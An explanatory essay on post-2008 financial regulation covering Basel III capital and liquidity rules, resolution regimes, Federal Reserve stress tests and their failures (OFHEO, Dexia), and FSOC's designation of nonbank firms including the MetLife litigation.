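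The Basel Committee listed the lack of any constraint on leverage among the weaknesses of the old system. Basel III's minimum leverage ratio of 3 percent still lets a bank have exposures of 33 times its capital, which is about Citigroup's official leverage at the end of 2007. But the new ratio is stricter than this comparison suggests, because it counts much that Citigroup had moved off its balance sheet. It also requires as much capital for a government bond as for a loan to a struggling shop. If it were the only rule, a bank would do best to buy the riskier asset, so regulators use it alongside the risk-weighted ratio.

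Banks can also make their figures look better before reporting dates, as Bear Stearns did before 2008. The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the effects of too-big-to-fail reforms* (2020) warns that a bank could briefly reduce its activity in some markets at the end of the year to lower its surcharge score. In 2019 the Basel Committee tightened disclosure of the leverage ratio because of similar worries.

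### Surviving a month without new loans

The liquidity coverage ratio asks whether a bank could pay its way through 30 bad days:

liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net outflows over 30 days

The ratio has to be at least 100 percent. Our bank has $300 billion of cash and government bonds. Regulators assume that in a bad month households withdraw 5 percent of their $500 billion of insured deposits, or $25 billion, and businesses withdraw 40 percent of their $250 billion of deposits, or $100 billion. They also assume that other financial firms renew none of the $85 billion of unsecured loans due that month, and that businesses draw a tenth of the $250 billion of promised credit, or $25 billion. These outflows total $235 billion. If the bank can count on $35 billion from its own borrowers, the net outflow is $200 billion and the ratio is 150 percent.

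If the bank replaces $150 billion of household deposits with more short-term loans from financial firms, net outflows rise to $342.5 billion and the ratio drops to 88 percent. Bear Stearns had funded itself largely with this kind of money, which lenders can withdraw quickly. A companion rule, the net stable funding ratio, covers a full year. Both rules depend on assumed rates of withdrawal, so a bank that meets them can still fail if its customers withdraw money faster than assumed.

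### Swaps and missing data

A clearing house is a firm that stands between the buyer and seller of a contract, so that each deals only with the clearing house. In the earlier example of four firms in a circle, it would see that their debts cancel out. It also collects collateral from both sides at the start, and more each day as prices move.

After the crisis, the G20 governments agreed that standardized derivatives should go through clearing houses and that firms should report all derivatives to central databases. AIG's swaps were mostly custom-made, so the clearing requirement would not have covered them. Other rules now require collateral for many custom contracts, which would have made it much more expensive for AIG to sell so many swaps.

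According to the FSB, clearing has replaced large banks' direct exposures to each other with exposures to a few clearing houses. That makes the network of contracts easier to see, but it also makes the failure of a clearing house far more dangerous.

Dodd-Frank created the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, to collect data on the whole financial system for FSOC. The office can set standards for how firms report data and can subpoena data from any financial firm, bank or not. Nobody knew the size of the repo market in 2008. Even with its legal powers, the office did not start regularly collecting data on the part of that market that bypasses clearing houses until late 2024, sixteen years after Lehman failed.

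### Letting a large bank fail

Lehman's bankruptcy spread panic, and the rescue of AIG left taxpayers carrying the risk. Dodd-Frank was meant to give governments an alternative to both. Large firms must write a living will, a plan for closing them without wrecking the financial system. If ordinary bankruptcy would be too dangerous, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, can take over the firm. It must remove the managers responsible and make shareholders and creditors bear losses. If that does not cover the cost, other large financial firms must pay the rest.

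International rules also require the largest banks to issue bonds that the authorities can turn into shares in an emergency. These bonds and the bank's capital must together equal at least 18 percent of risk-weighted assets, or $93.6 billion for our bank. If losses used up its capital, the bondholders would become the new owners, and the bank could stay open without its depositors losing money.

It is hard to know whether this would work. American regulators rejected the first round of living wills in 2014. The FSB found in 2020 that the average globally important bank still had over a thousand subsidiaries in more than 40 countries or territories. In its final report, the FSB (2021) acknowledged that its evidence was indirect, because few banks had gone through the process. The most important case since then, Credit Suisse, is discouraging. When the bank was close to failing in March 2023,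 the Swiss authorities did not use the resolution plan they had prepared, and instead arranged a takeover by UBS supported by state guarantees.

### From crisis to full force

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2008 | Lehman Brothers fails |
| July 2010 | Dodd-Frank becomes law |
| December 2010 | The Basel Committee publishes Basel III |
| January 2013 | Banks begin a gradual phase-in |
| January 2015 | The 4.5 percent minimum applies in full |
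| December 2017 | The committee agrees on the output floor |
| January 2019 | The conservation buffer, surcharge and liquidity coverage ratio apply in full |
| January 2023 | The output floor starts at 50 percent, a year late because of the pandemic |
| January 2028 | The output floor reaches 72.5 percent |

Dodd-Frank became law within two years of Lehman's failure, but the last piece of Basel III will take more than nineteen years. Some of the delay was deliberate, because forcing all banks to reach higher ratios at once could have cut off lending or set off the kind of fire sale the rules are supposed to prevent. Dodd-Frank also left most of the details to regulators, who had to write hundreds of rules.

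The United States still has not adopted the 2017 part of the agreement. Its regulators proposed a version in 2023, revised it in 2024 and replaced it in March 2026. The new version had no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress on December 1 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

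### Are the banks safer?

Banks have more capital. According to the Federal Reserve, common equity at 33 large American banks rose from 5.5 percent of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to 12.2 percent in early 2016. Measuring from early 2009 makes the increase look larger, because banks had just suffered huge losses, but the 2016 figure is still well above what the old rules required.

The most thorough attempt to measure the effects is the FSB's evaluation, which covers the surcharge, the convertible bonds, closer supervision and the new resolution powers. Its working group compared large banks with smaller ones before and after the reforms, and countries that had adopted more of the reforms with those that had adopted fewer. Six academics checked its methods. The FSB helped design the rules it was judging, but it reports several findings that do not favour them.

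Large banks borrow at a discount because lenders expect the government to rescue them. If the reforms had ended that expectation, the discount should have shrunk. It has fallen since 2012 and tends to be smaller in countries that adopted more of the reforms, but on average it was still at least as large as before the crisis. The Financial Stability Board cautions that the pre-crisis figure may be a poor benchmark because markets then underestimated risk. Investors now demand higher interest on bonds that would take losses if a bank failed, especially those from riskier banks, so they seem to believe at least partly that authorities would use their new powers to impose those losses.

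The evaluation also covered estimates of systemic risk based on share prices. One of these was broadly stable from 2000 to 2019 except during the crisis. This is weak evidence of safety, because the measure was also stable just before the crisis.

The FSB also estimated that the reforms, by making crises less frequent and less severe, bring benefits worth 0.30 percent of GDP, or $216 billion across its member economies. It put the cost at 0.09 percent of GDP, or $65 billion, assuming that banks pass the whole expense of higher requirements on to borrowers, who then invest less. Most of the assumptions understate the case for the reforms, for example that a crisis does no lasting harm to the economy. But the benefit depends on how far extra capital lowers the chance of a crisis, and crises are too rare for anyone to know this precisely.

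### Too much capital or too little?

Banks object that capital is expensive. If shareholders expect a return of 10 percent and lenders want 3 percent, a bank with 5 percent capital and 95 percent debt pays 3.35 percent a year for its funding. At 10 percent capital, it pays 3.70 percent. If it passes the difference on, borrowers pay 0.35 percentage points more, and some business moves to lenders with lighter rules. In *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again* (2026), Wiener argues that the latest American proposal would bring banks back into a mortgage market they had pulled back from.

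EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that the 2023 proposal would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16 percent for affected banks, and the 2024 version by 9 percent for globally important banks. The R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the decision to drop the 2023 version. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues that they performed exceptionally well in the pandemic, the first real test of the reforms.

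The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig reject the arithmetic in their 2013 book *The Bankers' New Clothes*. A bank with twice the capital is a safer investment, so its shareholders should accept a lower return. If they accepted 6.5 percent in the example, the bank's funding would still cost 3.35 percent. In practice, debt is still cheaper for banks, partly because interest is tax-deductible and partly because lenders expect a rescue. But Admati and Hellwig point out that taxpayers pay for both advantages, so society as a whole saves nothing. They want banks to have capital of 20 to 30 percent of total assets, which for our bank would mean at least $200 billion instead of $55 billion.

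Hellwig (2021), in *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis*, adds that the FSB views the role of capital too narrowly, because a bank with plenty of capital has less need to sell assets after a loss. In the earlier fire sale, each of the ten banks had to sell $31 million of loans after a $2 million loss. If each had started with $25 million of capital instead of $6 million, it would have needed to sell only $6 million of loans to restore its 25 percent capital ratio. This seems to me the best argument for much higher capital requirements, because it concerns the whole system and not just individual banks.

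Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, criticized the rules as too complex in a 2012 speech with Vasileios Madouros, *The dog and the frisbee*. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing physics, and they argued that regulators also do better with simple rules when the future is very uncertain. The first Basel agreement had 30 pages and Basel III had 616. In a sample of about 100 large banks, a simple leverage ratio from the end of 2006 was a better predictor of which banks would get into trouble than the risk-weighted ratio. That supports a strong leverage requirement, but not necessarily relying on it alone, because few of those banks had been subject to one, so most had little reason to game the ratio.

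### March 2020

The pandemic tested both the banks and the markets around them. The FSB's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020) dates the worst period from about March 11 to March 23. Companies and investors wanted cash so badly that they sold even US government bonds, which people normally buy in a panic. Large amounts of ten-year Treasury bonds became extremely hard to sell without moving the price, and by one measure the market's capacity to absorb such sales fell 93 percent below its February average. Investors pulled money out of funds that lend to companies for short periods, and the markets for such loans shut down for days. On March 16 the main US stock index fell 12 percent.

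Banks absorbed the shock instead of spreading it, which the FSB attributes partly to the post-crisis reforms. But governments also supported households and businesses on a huge scale, so banks never faced the loan losses that such a deep recession would normally cause. The episode is good evidence that banks were stronger than in 2008, but it does little to show that they could have survived without help.

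Outside the banks, central banks had to act as lenders and buyers of last resort. They bought bonds on a large scale, and the Federal Reserve promised to support money market funds and buy corporate bonds. Much of the effect came from the promise alone. Companies' borrowing costs began to fall on March 23, when the Fed announced it would buy corporate bonds, although it did not start buying them in the market until May 12. The FSB thinks it highly likely that the stress would have become much worse if central banks had not intervened. It also warns that investors may now take more risk because they expect another rescue.

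The fund industry's trade association, ICI (2020), replied that the turmoil was primarily a health crisis. A health crisis did cause it, but that does not explain why some parts of the financial system spread the shock and others absorbed it.

Part of the explanation is that lending had moved from banks to other institutions. Investment funds, insurers, pension funds and other non-banks held 42 percent of the world's financial assets in 2008 and almost half by the time of the FSB's review. The assets of investment funds alone grew from about $21 trillion to $53 trillion between 2008 and 2018. Stricter rules for banks probably contributed to this shift by making bank loans more expensive, and low interest rates and the savings of ageing populations probably contributed too. Nobody has cleanly separated the effects of these causes.

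The rules may also have made banks less willing to buy bonds from investors who need to sell quickly and hold them until another buyer appears. Many banks have cut back this business since the crisis, and the FSB lists regulatory constraints among the possible reasons dealers could not absorb the wave of sales in March 2020. Some of the sellers had borrowed heavily to hold Treasury bonds, much as investment banks had borrowed to hold mortgage securities before 2008. The FSB found that authorities still had difficulty collecting the data needed to trace how risk moves between banks and non-banks.

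## How do bank stress tests work, and what have they missed?

A stress test estimates how much capital a bank would have left after a severe recession, whereas a capital ratio describes the bank as it is today. The Federal Reserve tests the largest American banks every year, and since 2020 it has used the results to decide how much capital each of them needs.

### From a recession to a capital requirement

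The test starts with a scenario, an invented path for the economy. In the 2026 test, published in June (Federal Reserve, 2026), unemployment rose to 10 percent, and prices fell by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares. The Fed normally has unemployment peak at 10 percent or more, so the imagined slump is deeper when the real economy is doing well. The Fed intends this, because borrowers look safest in good times.

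The Fed then uses its own models and detailed data from each bank to estimate that bank's losses. For the bank in the earlier example, with $520 billion of risk-weighted assets, the models might project losses of 2 percent on its $400 billion of mortgages and 6 percent on its $300 billion of business loans.

| | $ billion | Share of risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|
| Common equity before the recession | 47 | 9.0% |
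| Losses on mortgages | −8 | |
| Losses on business loans | −18 | |
| Income before these losses | +12 | |
| Common equity at the lowest point | 33 | 6.3% |

The bank passes, because 6.3 percent is above the 4.5 percent minimum. The result also determines its stress capital buffer, which for these banks replaces the fixed conservation buffer of 2.5 percent. The stress capital buffer equals the projected fall in the ratio plus a year's planned dividends, and must be at least 2.5 percent. Our bank's ratio falls by 2.7 percentage points and its $3 billion of dividends add 0.6, so its buffer is 3.3 percent. Adding the 4.5 percent minimum and the bank's 1.5 percent surcharge brings the requirement to 9.3 percent, or about $48 billion. The bank is $1 billion short, so it must retain part of its profits.

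In the 2026 test, 32 banks had total hypothetical losses of $708 billion. Their combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, and every bank stayed above the minimum.

### Spring 2009

The first of these tests was an emergency measure. By the autumn of 2008, large banks could not credibly say how much they could lose on mortgages, so investors assumed the worst. In February 2009, supervisors began testing the 19 largest American banking groups, which together held two-thirds of the banking system's assets.

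*The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) explains the method. Supervisors gave the banks a range of two-year loss rates for each kind of loan, assuming a recession worse than forecasters expected. For example, the range was 3 to 4 percent for the safest mortgages and 21 to 28 percent for subprime ones. Each bank estimated its own losses and could depart from the range only with evidence. Supervisors then checked the estimates against their own benchmarks.

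Regulators published each bank's results on May 7, 2009. In the test's adverse scenario, the 19 banks could lose $599 billion over 2009 and 2010. They would lose 9.1 percent of their loans, a higher share than American banks had lost in any two years since 1920, even in the Great Depression. Nine banks had enough capital to withstand those losses. The other ten were $185 billion short based on their figures for the end of 2008, but asset sales, conversions of weaker capital into common equity and better earnings had already cut the gap to $75 billion.

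Supervisors normally keep such findings secret, and naming ten banks that need capital could easily start a run on them. Public money made naming them much safer, because the banks had six months to raise the capital and any that could not find private investors could get it from the Treasury. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025), Michael Barr, who was at the Treasury in 2009 and is now a Federal Reserve governor, gives this backstop much of the credit for the test's success. The backstop also made it easier to be strict, since supervisors have a reason not to find a capital shortfall if they have no way to cover it.

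Nine of the ten banks raised the money privately by the deadline. The price of insuring large banks' debt against default returned to its level from before the worst of the crisis. Huge lending by the Federal Reserve and the FDIC's guarantees of banks' debts also helped. The episode is good evidence for publishing honest results when money is available to cover the shortfalls, but little evidence either way about publishing them without that money.

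The Fed made the test annual in 2011. At first, the Fed could stop a bank from paying dividends if its test results were too weak or its planning was poor. Banks complained that the Fed judged their planning subjectively, and in 2020 the Fed stopped blocking dividends because of poor planning and introduced the stress capital buffer.

### A model nobody updated

The United States had already tried tying capital requirements to a stress test, for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies buy mortgages from lenders or guarantee them, and by mid-2008 they owned or guaranteed $5.2 trillion of American home loans. Their supervisor, a small agency called OFHEO, spent almost a decade designing the test, which took effect in 2002. That year, in a paper for Fannie Mae, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was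 "effectively zero".

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac both reported more capital than their stress test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. The government took them over in September 2008, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen studied why the stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed on ordinary 30-year mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business. Their regulator, OFHEO, had built its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it. In that data, borrowers who had put down less than 10 percent were about four times as likely to default as those who had put down more than 40 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Defaults in the crisis were four to five times what the model predicted.

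Frame and colleagues then re-estimated the same model every quarter, using only loan data from before each date. This alone halved the forecasting errors after 2006. At the time of the takeover, OFHEO's version projected losses of 0.51 percent of these mortgages under the official scenario. The updated version projected 1.7 percent, and one that also used credit scores and local economic data projected 3.7 percent.

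The scenario was also too mild. House prices fell by 11 percent in the test, but they actually fell by 18 percent. Few people at the time expected such a large fall, so this alone is a weak criticism. The assumption that prices would rise slightly for the first two and a half years is harder to excuse, because that is when new mortgages are most likely to default. With the actual path of prices and the best version of the model, the test would have shown the shortfall two years before the takeover.

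Even the improved test might not have saved the companies. It covered only loans they already had, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007. The companies would have looked healthy under the test until shortly before the housing market turned, and then would have needed a lot of capital very quickly. To comply, they might have had to cut their support for new mortgages in a falling market, which could have made the crisis worse.

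OFHEO had reasons not to change the model. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone to reproduce it, and to take public comments on the rule, so any substantial change was slow and laborious. The agency also depended on Congress for its budget, and the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. Frame and colleagues blame both the disclosure rules and the politics, but one case is not enough to tell which mattered more.

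### Dexia passes

The European Banking Authority tested 90 banks in 2011. The pass mark was a 5 percent ratio of core Tier 1 capital, which is close to common equity. Eight banks failed, with a combined shortfall of only €2.5 billion, according to Agence Europe's *Barnier says stress tests are earnest and credible*. The ratio of Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank, fell from 12.1 to 10.4 percent in the test, and only eight banks had a better result, according to FIRSTonline's *Dexia e le bugie degli stress test*. Dexia had to be rescued that October, and Belgium paid €4 billion for the Belgian part of the bank.

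In the summer of 2011, investors were worried that governments in the euro area would default, but the stress test scenario did not include a default. Publishing a scenario with one would have been awkward for European authorities while they were trying to convince investors that it would not happen. Dexia also relied heavily on short-term borrowing, and a high capital ratio does not guarantee that lenders will renew their loans.

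The European Commission defended the test by saying that markets for government debt had deteriorated since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This was true, but a stress test is supposed to cover conditions worse than those when it is run. The Commission's better argument was that the tests had been transparent about banks' exposure to governments. Investors who distrusted the official scenario could use figures on that exposure to estimate the effect of a default themselves.

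### What the tests leave out

A bank can pass the test every year and still be exposed to a risk that no scenario includes. Interest rates fell in both the 2025 and 2026 American scenarios, as they usually do in a recession, and falling rates raise the value of the bonds that banks own. Such a test would not detect a bank that is vulnerable to rising rates, as Silicon Valley Bank was in 2023. The Fed has tried other scenarios, including one that combined recession with high inflation and one in which large non-bank firms failed, but it did not use them to set requirements.

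Good years can also make the test easier. Loan losses in the 2026 test were larger than the year before, yet the banks' combined capital ratio fell by less than in other recent tests. This was partly because the banks had earned more in 2025, and the Fed's models project higher income during the imagined recession when recent income is strong. The fixed floor for peak unemployment only partly offsets this effect.

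A more basic limit is that the Fed calculates each bank's losses separately, so the test is still mostly a microprudential tool even though it covers all the large banks at the same time. For the ten similar banks described earlier, such a test would record each bank's first loss but miss the fire sale that followed. Fed governor Barr confirms in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the American test leaves out this contagion, and argues that the Fed should make up for it with cautious assumptions elsewhere. Those assumptions would add capital, but they wouldn't show which banks would bring each other down.

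Banks also adapt to the test. In the late 2010s some of them bought what Barr calls macro hedges, short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But they gave little real protection, because a bank would have to keep renewing them and their price would soar once a real recession began. Supervisors eventually stopped the practice.

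### Should banks see the test in advance?

This kind of gaming becomes easier when a bank knows more about the models, much as a developer can train an AI model to pass a known safety test. But since 2020 the models have also determined a legal requirement, and American agencies normally have to publish drafts of binding rules for comment. The Fed described its models every year, but not in enough detail for a bank to calculate its own result. In December 2024 the banks' trade associations sued, arguing that the Fed should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them.

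The Fed had announced that month that it would revise the test. PwC's *Our Take* (2025) reports that when the two sides asked the court to pause the case, the Fed said it intended to disclose the models and take comments on scenarios and important model changes. In April 2025 it proposed averaging the results, and in October it proposed disclosure and published the models. In February 2026 it froze the banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could consider the comments, which meant the 2026 test changed no bank's requirement. Barr voted against the freeze. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* (2026), he called it an example of the stagnation that a comment process would cause.

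The Fed adopted its final stress test rules on September 30, 2026, by a vote of 6 to 1. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Fed will ask for public input on scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. According to 鲍's Chinese news report on the vote, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, averaging starts in 2028 so that it uses only models that have been through public comment. Banks with large trading businesses will face two versions of a sudden market shock each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

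Averaging is meant to smooth requirements that jump from year to year. If our bank's buffer rose from 3.3 to 4.5 percent after one test, it would need another $6.2 billion at once without averaging. With averaging, it would need $3.1 billion more at first and the rest a year later if the next test gave the same result. The Fed expects the rules to cut the yearly swings by about half without materially changing the overall level of capital. But if a bank really has become riskier, its requirement takes an extra year to catch up.

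Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's supervision, argues that openness gives the public more assurance that capital requirements reflect the risks banks take. The trade associations say that outside comments make the test more accurate and help banks plan. These arguments have some merit, since a secret model can be wrong for years without any outsider noticing. OFHEO's published equations allowed Frame and colleagues to show why its test had failed. But they did so only after the crisis, and publication had not led anyone to fix the model beforehand.

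Barr cast the only vote against the final rules. He had argued in October 2025 that banks would complain about the parts of a model that raise their requirements and keep quiet about those that are too lenient, so each round of comments would tend to push capital down. He also warned that banks might buy more of whatever the published models treat as safe. If many of them did, they would share the same weakness. He expected banks to invest less in their own risk models as well.

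The October proposal changed the models as well as publishing them. According to Barr, the new models for losses from loans, trading and mishaps such as fraud would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or $115 billion in capital. The Fed's staff proposal said that a new model of bank income would largely offset this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the income model relies on the banks' own estimates. The proposal accepted that banks would game the tests more but did not try to measure how much capital would be lost as a result.

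The history of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac supports Barr's worry about stale models. The Fed is in a stronger position than OFHEO was, because it does not depend on Congress for its budget and plans to review the test every year. Even so, corrections could become so slow and contested that the staff stop proposing them.

Barr would rather separate the stress test from the capital requirement. The Fed would set buffers by an ordinary published rule, keep them high enough that total capital did not fall, and use the test to look for weaknesses. It could then keep the models private, change them quickly and run several scenarios a year. Barr concedes that buffers would fit individual banks less well, and would let the Fed impose a special requirement on a bank in exceptional cases.

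## Who decides which firms are systemically important?

The Fed's stress tests and most of the new capital rules cover large banks. Much of the trouble in 2008 came from other kinds of firms, such as AIG and Lehman Brothers, and no American authority could simply decide to put such a firm under a large bank's rules. Dodd-Frank gave that power to FSOC, the council of regulators it created, which can formally designate a firm as systemically important and so subject it to stricter rules. FSOC has designated four companies in this way, and none is still designated.

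### The council and its powers

FSOC has ten voting members. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and eight others head the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, and the federal agencies responsible for national banks, securities, derivatives, credit unions, housing finance and consumer protection. The tenth is an insurance expert appointed by the president. Five more members, including three state regulators, take part without a vote.

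Congress told FSOC to identify risks to financial stability and respond to emerging threats. Congress also wanted investors to stop expecting the government to rescue large firms. FSOC monitors markets, looks for gaps between regulators and passes information among them, and it can ask the Office of Financial Research for data. It cannot write rules for a whole market, but it can recommend that a regulator tighten its own rules, and the regulator may decline. FSOC also has a separate power to designate clearing houses and payment systems as systemically important, and it designated eight in 2012.

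The council's own office is small. Its budget for fiscal year 2027, which also pays for the insurance expert's office, is $9.3 million, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). Staff at the member agencies do much of the monitoring.

### From first notice to final vote

Large banks get stricter rules automatically because of their size. For other firms, FSOC has to justify stricter rules under section 113 of Dodd-Frank, and only financial companies qualify. The federal judge Rosemary Collyer explained in *MetLife, Inc. v. Fin. Stability Oversight Council* (2016) that at least 85 percent of such a company's revenue or assets must be tied to financial activities. A technology company would normally fail this test, even if every bank depended on it.

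FSOC can then designate the firm if its "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or if its activities could do so because of their size, mix or links to other firms, whether or not the firm is in distress. Congress listed ten factors for FSOC to consider, including leverage, off-balance-sheet exposures, reliance on short-term debt and how far other agencies already regulate the firm.

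The procedure has changed little since 2019. The Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, a proposal from March 2026, describes these steps:

1. In Stage 1, FSOC studies the firm using public information and what regulators already know. It notifies the firm at least 60 days before voting on whether to go further.
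2. In Stage 2, it collects confidential data from the firm itself.
3. FSOC votes on a proposed designation. If it passes, the firm receives written reasons and can ask for a closed hearing.
4. FSOC votes again to make the designation final. The firm can then sue to overturn it.

The votes in steps 3 and 4 each require two-thirds of the voting members then serving (seven votes when all ten seats are filled), including the Treasury secretary. The secretary therefore has a veto, and because the president can fire the secretary, FSOC is unlikely to designate a firm against the wishes of the White House.

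After designation, the Federal Reserve supervises the firm. The Fed must set requirements for capital, liquidity and risk management, limit the firm's exposure to any one counterparty, and require it to write a living will. The Fed can also limit the firm's short-term debt. FSOC must review the designation every year and remove it if the firm no longer meets the legal standard.

The Fed writes these requirements only after a firm is designated, and writing them can take a long time. It never finished the capital rules for the three insurance companies on FSOC's list, so designation never had its full effect on them.

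### What happened to the four firms

| Firm | Designated | Label ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | FSOC removed it after AIG had shrunk |
| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | FSOC removed it after GE Capital had shrunk |
| Prudential | September 2013 | October 2018 | FSOC removed it after a new analysis |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A court overturned it |

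AIG was the obvious first candidate for designation as systemically important. By the time FSOC removed the designation, the company had wound down most of its swaps and was about half its pre-crisis size.

GE Capital was the lending arm of the industrial company General Electric. It relied heavily on commercial paper for funding, and when that market froze in 2008, it needed a federal guarantee to sell new debt. In April 2015, less than two years after the designation, General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and work with regulators to have the designation removed. GE Capital's assets fell from $549 billion at the end of 2012 to about $265 billion in early 2016. FSOC removed the designation after GE Capital had also greatly reduced its short-term borrowing and given up its American bank.

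General Electric's response is the best evidence that a label can change what a firm does. The company could have kept its lending business and accepted the Fed's rules, but it made itself less dangerous without FSOC ordering a single sale. But the label was only one cause. General Electric had been shrinking its lending arm since the crisis, and many of its shareholders wanted it to concentrate on making machines. MetLife's case adds some support. In January 2016, while still fighting its designation in court, MetLife announced that it would separate much of its American life insurance business, partly because the extra capital requirements could put that business at a disadvantage.

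Prudential's assets were larger in 2018 than when FSOC designated it. Two voting members had opposed the designation from the start. FSOC removed the label because it concluded that Prudential's distress would do less damage than it had originally thought. No American firm has carried the label since. The law professor Jeremy Kress called the removal unwise and illegal in his 2018 article *The Last SIFI*. (A SIFI is a systemically important financial institution.)

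### MetLife goes to court

MetLife was the largest life insurer in the United States. FSOC thought its distress could spread in two main ways. Firms that had lent to it or traded with it would lose money, and it might have to sell bonds quickly to pay customers who cashed in their policies, which could start a fire sale. FSOC also argued that existing regulation would not prevent this. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Risk Is in the Eye of the Beholder*, FSOC added that MetLife's complexity would make it hard to wind down.

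MetLife sued in January 2015. Judge Collyer agreed with FSOC that the company was eligible for designation, but she overturned the designation because she found fault with how FSOC had assessed the danger and with its refusal to consider the cost.

The argument about danger was about FSOC's own 2012 guidance, which listed six things to examine. Three concerned the damage a firm's distress would do: its size, its links to others, and how easily others could replace its services. The other three concerned how vulnerable the firm was: its leverage, its need for ready cash, and how closely regulators already watched it. FSOC assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It told the court that the guidance had never required an estimate of how likely distress was, according to midpage's case summary, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. Collyer thought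 the guidance plainly required FSOC to assess vulnerability. An agency may change its approach if it acknowledges and explains the change, but FSOC insisted that it had changed nothing.

Collyer held FSOC to its own guidance but did not rule that Dodd-Frank itself requires an estimate of a firm's chance of failing.

Collyer also found that FSOC had not shown how MetLife's distress would do enough harm to count as a threat under the guidance. MetLife complained that FSOC had added up what other firms had at stake without estimating what they would lose. A bank that has lent an insurer $1 billion and holds $900 million of bonds as security may lose only $100 million if the insurer defaults. FSOC replied that collateral can shift the damage without removing it. That is true if many lenders have to sell the same bonds at once, but FSOC could have estimated how large that effect might be.

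Collyer's reasoning about cost relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that the EPA, told to regulate where "appropriate", had to consider cost. Dodd-Frank tells FSOC to weigh any other "risk-related factors" it considers appropriate, and Collyer concluded that these include the cost of designation. MetLife had argued that designation could cost it billions of dollars and might make it more vulnerable. The law firm Dechert, which had represented the U.S. Chamber of Commerce on MetLife's side, wrote in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that an agency that ignores costs cannot know whether its decision does more harm than good.

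The government appealed. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew strongly disagreed with the ruling, as Lambert reported in *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'* (2016). FSOC argued that Dodd-Frank does not require a cost-benefit analysis, and that nobody could do a proper one because the Fed had not yet written the requirements. FSOC's 2026 proposal supports the second point. It would bring back cost-benefit analysis, but FSOC concedes that it will not know the new requirements when it does the analysis. For a firm whose business resembles a bank's, FSOC might therefore base its estimate on the cost of the rules for banks with at least $250 billion in assets.

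MetLife's *Brief for Appellee* (2016) lists more than twenty law professors who filed arguments in the appeal. Two of them, Daniel Schwarcz and David Zaring, argued in *Regulation by Threat* (2017) that designation works mainly as a deterrent. On this view, a firm that fears designation will avoid becoming dangerous, as long as it believes FSOC could really use its power. Demands for precise forecasts and cost estimates weaken the threat because they lead firms to expect that designation will be slow and easy to challenge. GE Capital's behaviour fits this argument, but it is a single case and the firm acted only after it was designated.

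The critics' argument about likelihood is stronger than their argument about cost. A test of how likely a firm is to fail is most reassuring in calm years, when risk is building up. AIG had the highest possible credit rating until 2005. An assessment that year of how likely it was to fail would probably have cleared it. Asking how its failure would affect the banks that had bought its swaps would at least have led someone to examine the contracts.

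The government, under a new administration, dropped its appeal in January 2018 before a higher court settled the matter. Other judges do not have to follow a single trial court's ruling, so it is still uncertain whether FSOC could designate a firm without weighing the cost.

### Designate the firm or regulate the activity?

The alternative to designation is to regulate an activity wherever it takes place. Suppose twelve investment funds promise investors their money back within a day but hold bonds that take weeks to sell. No single fund is large enough to threaten the system, but they might all have to sell at once. If FSOC designated the largest, its investors could move to the other eleven, and the risk would move with them. If a rule made all twelve hold more cash, investors could not avoid it by switching among them. The rule would also be fairer, since competitors would face the same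 costs.

This is the earlier macroprudential argument again, and the turmoil of March 2020 supports it, because many funds were selling at the same time. AIG's case supports the other side. Separate rules for selling swaps and for lending out bonds might have reduced its losses, but somebody also had to notice that one company was doing both.

The activities approach also needs a regulator that is able and willing to act. FSOC can recommend a rule for the twelve funds but cannot impose one. It can bring such a firm under stricter rules without waiting for another agency only by designating it, so the order in which FSOC tries the two approaches matters a lot.

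### Four versions of the guidance

FSOC publishes guidance on how it intends to use its power. Since 2012, it has revised this guidance each time the presidency has passed from one party to the other, though the first two revisions came two or three years later.

| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try activities first? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis before designation? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
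| Assess how likely distress is? | FSOC said no, the court yes | Yes | No | Yes |
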